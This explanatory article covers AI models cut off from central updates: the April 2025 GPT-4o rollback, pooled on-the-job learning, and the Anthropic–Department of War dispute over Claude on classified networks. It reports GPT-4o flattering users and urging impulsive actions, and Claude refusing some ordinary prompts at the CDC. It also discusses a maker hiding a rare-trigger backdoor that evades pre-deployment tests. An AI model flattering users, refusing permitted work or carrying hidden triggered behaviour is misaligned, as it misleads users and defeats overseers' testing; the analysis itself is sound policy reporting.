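# Air-gapped and on-premises AI deployments cut off from central updates

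## What it means for a deployed model to be cut off from central updates

Most people who use an AI model reach it over the internet, on computers that its maker runs. The maker can change the model for every user at once, at any time. A *central update* is a change that a maker or host applies to every copy it serves, without any action by the users. Some models run elsewhere, such as on classified government networks, in the server rooms of hospitals and banks, or on the servers of people who downloaded them. The maker often cannot alter such a model, take it back or see how people use it. A model running in that position is a *cut-off deployment*. Improvements and corrections that a company sends to all its copies would reach cut-off deployments late or not at all, and the delay in improvements is relevant to the debate about how suddenly AI could improve.

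### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. In practice, the weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

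Running a model, called inference, means loading the weights into the chips' memory and passing text through them. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips then combine the numbers for those tokens with the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. None of this alters the weights, no matter how many questions the model answers. If a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually because the software around the model saved notes and fed them back in.

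A hosted model can change overnight because it runs on the maker's servers. The user's phone only sends text to those servers and displays the reply. If the maker replaces the model on Monday evening, Tuesday's questions go to the new one, under the same name and in the same window.

The weights are only one of the things a host controls. GPT-5 is a model, to take an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A company that hosts the whole system can change any of the following centrally:

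- the weights, by further training or by swapping in another model
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation
- the safety filters, which block harmful requests or answers
- the tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- the stored memory, meaning saved notes about users and databases of recent facts
- access itself: who may use the model, and whether anyone may

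All the running copies that one operator can change together make up a *fleet*.

### A fleet-wide change: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can change a centrally updated fleet. GPT-4o was then answering a large part of ChatGPT's traffic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the early signals over the weekend and decided by Sunday to act. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April Sam Altman,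 OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out on 29 April and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. That figure covers the whole product, so it is better read as an upper limit on how many people used the flattering version. Few of them are likely to have known that anything had changed, because OpenAI had expected the difference to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, so this kind of update was not unusual.

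Before the fault appeared, OpenAI had added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after a trial with a small group of users went well. Reactions from many users were therefore used to retrain a single model that went out to everybody.

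*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone may download. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded, and it had no central means of monitoring what those copies did. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off any filter that came with them. Isolation does, however, protect a private copy of a good model from a bad update.

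### Five degrees of separation

Between ChatGPT and a sealed machine lies a range of arrangements, which differ in how much the maker can still do after delivery.

1. **Hosted by the maker.** ChatGPT is the familiar case. The maker can change everything on the list above.
2. **Maker-managed hardware on the customer's site.** The customer houses the machines and the maker looks after them over a network link. Google sells an arrangement of this sort as the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud. Updates still come from the maker, although a contract may let the customer postpone them.
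3. **Self-hosted with internet access.** A company downloads gpt-oss-120b and runs it on servers that it owns or rents. It can fetch a newer model any afternoon, but the maker cannot install one for it.
4. **Air-gapped, with updates carried in.** An *air-gapped* network has no connection to the internet, so data and software enter only by a controlled transfer. Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025, and by August of that year the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).
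5. **Air-gapped and never updated.** Suppose a research group copies an open-weight model onto a workstation with no network connection and leaves it there for the life of the machine. The model stays as it was on the day of the copy.

A deployed model is cut off from central updates if its owner has to act for it to be updated. This includes both kinds of air-gapped model and all self-hosted models, even those with internet access that their owners could update in an hour. When a host finds a fault, it can fix every copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. An owner who is content with last year's model, or who has spent months testing it, may not update it for a long time.

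A model can be cut off from its maker and still receive central updates if another company hosts it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI model, based its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot cannot alter Composer, but Cursor can alter it for all its customers at once, so they could still get a sudden upgrade, like users of any other centrally updated model.

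People often use "on-premises", "open-weight" and "air-gapped" as if they meant roughly the same thing. *On-premises* describes where the hardware stands (at the customer's own site), "open-weight" describes who may have the file, and "air-gapped" describes the network. They come apart in ordinary cases:

| Deployment | On-premises | Open-weight | Air-gapped | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | no | no | no |
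| Maker-managed servers at a customer's site | yes | usually not | no | no |
| Composer 2.5, hosted by Cursor | no | built on an open-weight model | no | no |
| gpt-oss-120b on servers a company rents | no | yes | no | yes |
| o3 on Venado | yes | no | yes | yes |

Of the three, only an air gap is enough by itself to cut a model off from central updates, and many models are cut off without one. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about a bank's "on-premises AI" whether the maker can still reach the model.

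### The worry about pooled learning

The April 2025 update changed a fleet's manners. A *fleet-wide upgrade* would change its abilities: it is a central update that makes a whole fleet more capable at nearly the same time. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described an extreme version in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any job a person can.)

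The essay begins by observing that human workers are useful largely because they improve with practice, and that present models do not. Patel compares using these models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played the instrument. A model loses whatever it learned about a user's preferences when the session ends.

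Patel then supposes that this weakness is fixed, and that copies of one model work across the economy, each learning its job as a person would. People cannot merge what they have learned, but the copies could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. It might become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role.

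Commenters on the essay mostly disputed when models would learn on the job and how fast the change would come. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI programmers would by then be speeding up the research. In that scenario the change is gradual, with extra training runs on data from real work, first weekly and later daily. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job would be very useful but noted that it might take a lot of computing power, which would slow the leap. He also thought that other problems, such as plain confusion, kept the models of the time from doing many useful tasks.

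Patel has since revised the argument twice, in different directions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he took up a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents could bring what they learn at work back to a "hive mind model", which absorbs it in batches. But he now expected the change to come gradually, with human-level learning another five to ten years off and rivals copying each step. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job but the millionth would learn little that the others had missed. By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagined a base model that changes every day by learning from millions of work sessions, and he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. He conceded that merging many customers' updated copies of the weights back into a common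 model may be a harder technical problem than updating a single copy.

A narrow form of the process already exists. Cursor collects billions of tokens of its users' interactions with the current model, turns them into a training signal, adjusts all the weights and can ship a new version every five hours. Cursor used similar methods on an earlier model that suggests edits as a programmer types, producing a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These gains are useful, but they are limited to programming and come from a training pipeline that engineers run, which is far short of a model that teaches itself every job. They do show that the infrastructure for pooling interaction data and sending out updated models works.

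### The counterclaim

One objection is that such a jump could not happen everywhere at once, because too many copies are out of anyone's reach. The most similar published objection came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, when Patel put the argument to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Nadella said it would be "game set match" if a single model were the most widely deployed in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously. He did not think the world looked like that. Customers use several models, and he doubted that any one of them would pull ahead in every field, region and market segment.

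Nadella was talking about competition, which only divides one big fleet into several, each of which could still jump. Cut-off deployments raise a different objection because they are outside the loop even when they run the same model. A copy on a classified network sends no experience back to the pool and receives no new weights from it. It could in principle learn from its own work, but a small site would be at a disadvantage. Patel estimates that a lone user running a personal set of weights might get less than a hundredth of the computing efficiency of a large shared service. He also expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. If he is right, staying outside the loop will get more expensive, and fewer organisations will choose it.

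Whether the objection matters depends first on the *cut-off share*, the part of all AI use that runs on cut-off deployments. This share varies with the unit of measurement, so a percentage means little without its unit. A hospital's private server may serve many people but process few tokens, while a weapons laboratory's supercomputer may use a lot of computing power but serve hardly any people.

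Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all tokens came from cut-off copies running three months behind. Nine-tenths of AI use would then change within a day or two of an upgrade, and the rest about three months later. The cut-off copies would be a *lagging tail*, which delays the last part of the upgrade without reducing its eventual size. They would limit the upgrade itself only if the fleet needed something it could not get from them, such as experience of work that happens nowhere else, or if they kept doing important work with old weights long after everyone else had moved on. The *update lag*, the time between a model's public release and its use in a given place, therefore matters as much as the share of use that is cut off. A secret network that receives new models within weeks is a very different obstacle from a workstation that never receives one.

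## Claude on US classified networks: what the maker can change after delivery

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, which it accesses through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Outsiders rarely learn who controls what in such an arrangement, but a good deal became public in 2026 because the two sides quarrelled over a contract and Anthropic sued. The most detailed record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 27 August.

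The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept, and on 26 February it refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He invoked two statutes, so two courts reviewed largely the same decision.

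### What Anthropic can do to a delivered copy

Judge Lin's summary judgment order sets out facts that the Department did not contest about what happens to Claude after delivery. Anthropic provides the model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and has no further part in the deployment. The delivered model is static and cannot degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts that the Department's staff give it.

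The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, which work rather differently on the Department's systems. First, Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and the effects of this training are in the weights, so every copy of the weights has them. Second, Anthropic runs safeguards for commercial customers that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Third, customers accept the terms of a usage policy. On the Department's systems this policy binds "purely" by contract, as the California court puts it, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Department uses the model.

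So the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were contract terms. If the Department had ignored them, Anthropic could not have intervened in the running model and might never have found out.

Two of the Department's own complaints are consistent with this. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation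 as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. In both cases the company's influence depended on someone making contact, and it would have had less need to ask how Claude was being used if it had been able to read the prompts.

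Most of the technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company's chief science officer submitted another. Anthropic had an interest in looking harmless, but the Department, which controls the systems and had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, did not do so. Its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their argument. This makes his declaration unusually good evidence on a subject about which companies and militaries rarely make checkable claims. However, it describes only Anthropic's arrangement, and other suppliers may have negotiated different terms.

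### How a new version replaces the old one

Ramasamy's declaration says that Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model and completely replacing the old one. Ordinary software, by contrast, can be patched by changing only a few files.

Anthropic supplies the replacement model. The Department and the cloud providers that will run the model then test its security and do their own evaluations, giving it prompts that mimic real tasks and comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, though it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. The new model goes into operational use only after approval, and the old one stays in use until then.

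OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o from every user without asking anyone. If a version of Claude Gov had shown the same fault, Anthropic could only have warned the Department and offered a different version. Intelligence analysts would have kept receiving flattering answers until the Department replaced the faulty copy.

Changes within the Department's own networks need not be slow. Once the Department has approved a model, it or its cloud contractor may be able to switch many copies at once, much as Cursor can switch all its customers to a new Composer. Those copies would form a fleet that Anthropic does not operate.

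### The government's change of argument

Michael made the Department's written case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also described a risk of "drift", where the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. These worries would be reasonable for a hosted model, but they do not apply to a static copy that Anthropic cannot reach.

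On 17 March, after Anthropic had sued, Michael repeated the warning in a declaration to the court, saying it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped the claim about interference during an operation and wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden harmful behaviour. They told the court that whether the company had real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

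Judge Lin treated this shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she set the designation aside. She also found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

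The later argument still deserves technical consideration, because Anthropic would have to build any sabotage into the Department's Claude before delivery. It would have to choose the harmful behaviour without knowing what the model would be doing when the behaviour appeared, and could not wait for an operation it disliked and then act. It would also have to get the model past the Department's tests. The testers use prompts like those they expect in practice, so they would probably notice a model that refused to analyse foreign intelligence. A behaviour that appeared only on some rare cue would be much harder to find, because no tester can try every prompt and nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

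Judge Lin decided that the Department had offered no evidence that such tests would miss a hidden behaviour, but she did not settle whether they would catch one. The Department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology and did not claim to have found anything malicious. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Judge Lin observed that many other suppliers of defence software could also try to slip an unwanted function into an update.

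The closest the government came to a real example was a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, where Claude refused some prompts. But the agency was using the general commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct the problem, and nothing in the record suggested bad faith. The customer ran into restrictions it did not want, but that does not amount to sabotage.

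### Replacement as the maker's only technical channel

With the kill switch ruled out, the only technical way Anthropic can affect such a site is by supplying a replacement model. Fixes, better skills and any new refusals Anthropic trains in must all wait for the next version. The company can also decline to supply another version, in which case the old one keeps working but slowly falls behind. Its other means of pressure are legal and commercial, such as a claim for breach of contract.

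The Department decides when to test a new version and whether to accept it. If it does not like the new version, it can keep the old one.

Anthropic receives neither the prompts nor the risk scores from these networks, only whatever feedback the Department chooses to give. The copies there would therefore add almost nothing to the kind of pooled learning that Patel imagines. They could still benefit from it, because a new version would include whatever earlier versions had learned from the hosted fleet by the time of delivery. The Department would get that learning in occasional large batches.

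### The D.C. Circuit and models "trapped in amber"

Hegseth's other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing on 19 May, the judges showed limited interest in the kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas invited the lawyers to set it aside, because the government would still face an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, representing the government, said that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well draw new red lines.

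On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had argued that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, Anthropic's inability to change the current copy was not enough to reassure the Department, because it would soon need a newer version.

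An air gap or a static model file protects a customer from sudden interference, but it does not make the customer independent. A military that wants current AI has to keep returning to someone who can train it, so the maker still has influence when the next delivery is due.

Still, the dependence has limits that the amber image leaves out. The Department can test the next version, refuse it, or buy from a competitor. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. All of those vendors would also shape each new version by training. So the need for updates explains why the Department has to care about its suppliers' intentions, but it does not show that Anthropic was a worse choice than the rest. The majority based that conclusion on the company's refusal to accept a contract term that the Department considered essential.

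It could do so because the 2018 law is broader than the statute in the California case. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" as declining to allow. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

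Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", that "manipulate" must also mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. By CCIA's account, her dissent dealt only with this question of meaning, so it did not rebut the majority's point about new versions. A reader can accept that point and still prefer her reading of the statute.

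The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute, and neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access a running copy. The courts differ mainly on how much a customer should have to prove about the next copy. Judge Lin wanted some concrete reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. majority gave the Department more deference on national security and did not require sabotage. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Department and argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable worry about a supplier's terms, but a weaker one about the software, because Anthropic had no technical means of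 enforcing those terms on a delivered copy.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It was still pending in mid-November. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court's interpretation of the statute may therefore change again, though a rehearing would be unlikely to disturb the facts about how Claude works.

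### The order to remove Claude within 180 days

Anthropic cannot withdraw a delivered copy, so only the Department can take Claude off its networks. In early March 2026 (the two courts' dates differ by a day), its chief information officer ordered every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The deadline fell at the start of September. The order also covered the Department's contractors.

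Civilian agencies moved much faster. Within hours of the President's announcement on 27 February, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, began suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury had stopped using them by the end of the following week. When staff reach a model over a network, an administrator can end the service by blocking the connection. Six months looks long by comparison, especially since the officials who allowed it had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

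Part of the explanation is that other software depends on the model. Contractors had built products around Claude, and trade associations told the California court that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The Department may not have had a full list of those uses. The D.C. Circuit defended the Department's "clean break" partly because examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Anyone replacing a model has to find everywhere it is used, as well as test a substitute.

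But 180 days is poor evidence of how long a replacement takes. The President and Hegseth had both announced a six-month transition on 27 February, before the Department had produced any paperwork for the designation, and the removal order matches that figure. It is better read as the longest delay the Department's leaders would tolerate. Switching to another supplier's model is also more work than accepting the next Claude, because the surrounding software may need changes too. New suppliers also need vetting, and Anthropic's took 18 months before it received its Top Secret facility clearance. A routine upgrade from an existing supplier could be far quicker.

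On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the first designation and the orders that went with it, but left the Department free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported at the time that this refusal left contractors barred from using Claude on defence contracts.

How much Claude the Department had removed by September is unclear, and there seems to be no public count of the systems involved. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, says that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But according to the California order, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin, writing five days before the deadline, referred in the order to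 the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". She also cited news reports from April, after the order to remove Anthropic's products, that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

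## How quickly new models reach the Pentagon's classified networks

Classified networks have not always received newer models quickly, although the D.C. Circuit assumed that the Pentagon would soon need a newer Claude than the one it had. The earliest well-dated case is from 2024, when Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies to use on Top Secret material. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the service went live on 2 May and that about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

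The update lag was 415 days, or about thirteen and a half months, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft's project took longer, 18 months, because the company started it in 2022, before GPT-4 was public. That time included the overhaul of an AI supercomputer in Iowa.

That number is somewhat uncertain. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service after it went live, so analysts probably began to rely on it later. But OpenAI had released revised versions of GPT-4 by then, and if Microsoft installed one of those, the lag for that version was shorter.

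Much of Microsoft's work went into building an environment where a model could run, and a later model could use the same one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on military networks takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude there, calls it "simple". But any replacement must first pass strict security reviews, which are slower. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

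A new model can reach an air-gapped network in less than a year. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Los Alamos had it running on a classified network by August, at most four and a half months later. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so its speed does not show how quickly the Pentagon's procedures work, but it suggests that approvals and preparation cause more of the delay than the lack of an internet connection.

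### The 30-day target

Pete Hegseth tried to shorten the approvals through the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo he signed on 9 January. He wrote that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models could go into use within 30 days of public release. He also made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

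A procurement criterion puts pressure on suppliers, because a company that needs half a year to prepare a government version should lose to one that needs three weeks. But the government itself causes much of the delay, and Hegseth tried to shorten that delay too. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. He wanted each part of the Department to accept another's security authorisation quickly instead of repeating the review. Programme managers were to buy modular systems, in which a third party can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

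A 30-day lag would keep classified networks far more current. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days. With GPT-4's lag, a classified network would always be six or seven models behind. With a 30-day lag, it would have the latest model half the time and the previous one the other half.

Faster approval leaves less time to find faults in a model that, in Claude's case at least, the maker could not reach after delivery. Hegseth accepted this openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Approvals can speed up because reviewers work more efficiently or because someone overrules them, and it is impossible to tell which from the shorter lag alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that reviewers had been overruled in the case of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 15 March about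 his reported decision to let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA).

Hegseth's own forecasts are a reason not to assume that new models arrive as quickly as the target specifies. In mid-January, he said that Grok would go live inside the Department that month and that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every network, classified and unclassified (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026). Grok did not reach the Department's main unclassified platform until 31 August.

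### The May 2026 agreements

Until late February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A defence official confirmed the deal with xAI on 23 February. Sam Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The government had broken with Anthropic hours earlier.

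The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a broader announcement that followed on 1 May, names eight companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are to deploy their technology in network environments at Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers data classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 (IL7), a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

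Emil Michael described two of the eight companies, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure companies, which supply the computers that models run on, so the number of companies is not the number of new models. He also said the group included open-source providers, which was new for the Department.

The announcement did not mean that any models were running. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the companies were under contract and others were still settling details. The Department did not say when the models would be available. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, expected additional models on its GenAI.mil platform "within the next few months", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Yet by June the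 White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the agreements as a step that "places advanced AI systems directly in the hands of our warfighters".

The best figure suggesting that the lag is shrinking comes from *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Newer suppliers told Reuters that the military now took less than three months to bring them onto secret and top-secret systems, down from 18 months or longer. The suppliers are anonymous, and the figure measures how long a company waits for access, not how old its model is on arrival. A company could get access within ten weeks and install a model that had been public for a year. Still, the next version from a supplier that already has access should arrive faster, because the clearances and computing environment are already in place.

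### Which models are in use

The clearest evidence that new models were working on the classified networks came on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Department's classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Claude had run on classified networks as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control and data-analysis system, but that work had moved "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both.

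ChatGPT and Grok are in use on a classified system, but Michael gave no version numbers or starting dates and did not say whether the 90% counted systems, users or tasks. He had also led the break with Anthropic, which makes his account of what the users like less reliable than his claim that the models are running.

If "months ago" in his remark means at least two months, Maven had stopped using Claude by about 10 July, some four and a half months after the February agreements. That is an upper limit on the time from agreement to use if ChatGPT or Grok took over at once, and the actual time could have been much shorter. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already deployed for military scenarios before 1 May, but does not say on which networks. The update lag cannot be calculated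 from these dates because the versions Maven received have not been made public. There seems to be no public confirmation that models from the other companies in the May announcement are in use at IL6 or IL7.

The NSA reportedly adopted Mythos when the model was not yet public, Breaking Defense noted on 1 May. Mythos may therefore have reached a classified network before its public release, but Breaking Defense did not say whether the NSA ran it on one.

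| Model and place | Public release | In use | Update lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Top Secret intelligence cloud | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024, before accreditation | about 13½ months |
| o3, Venado at Los Alamos | 16 April 2025 | by August 2025 | at most 4½ months |
| Mythos, NSA (network unknown) | not public at the time | spring 2026, according to press reports | below zero |
| ChatGPT and Grok, Maven | versions undisclosed | by September 2026, perhaps by July | unknown |

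The lag between a model's release and its arrival on classified networks has very probably fallen since 2024, but how much is uncertain because the two dated cases come from different agencies and no model version is given for the most recent Pentagon case. There is no public example of a classified Pentagon network receiving a named model within 30 days of its release.

### GenAI.mil as a comparison

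The dates are much better documented for GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for unclassified work, which opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that a custom ChatGPT would join the platform. In June, an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. ChatGPT Mil launched alongside Grok on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. MeriTalk reports that both are accredited at Impact Level 5, for sensitive but unclassified information.

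A former defence official described preparing a model for the classified networks to Nextgov as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Department's networks, builds an environment for the model by finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and compiling the data the model will use. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

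The soldiers still got an older model. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that ChatGPT Mil was running GPT-5.4 Terra and that GPT-5.6 Terra, then OpenAI's latest, would come "soon". ChatGPT Mil was running the older model more than seven months after Hegseth's memo, on a network with less sensitive data than IL6 networks hold.

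The unclassified launch of ChatGPT Mil took nearly seven months, which is odd if classified launches take less than three. This may be partly because Maven already had a place for a language model, which Claude was vacating, while ChatGPT Mil was a full product with files, projects and custom assistants, and had to serve a workforce of more than three million. Suppliers may also be more likely to mention the quick cases.

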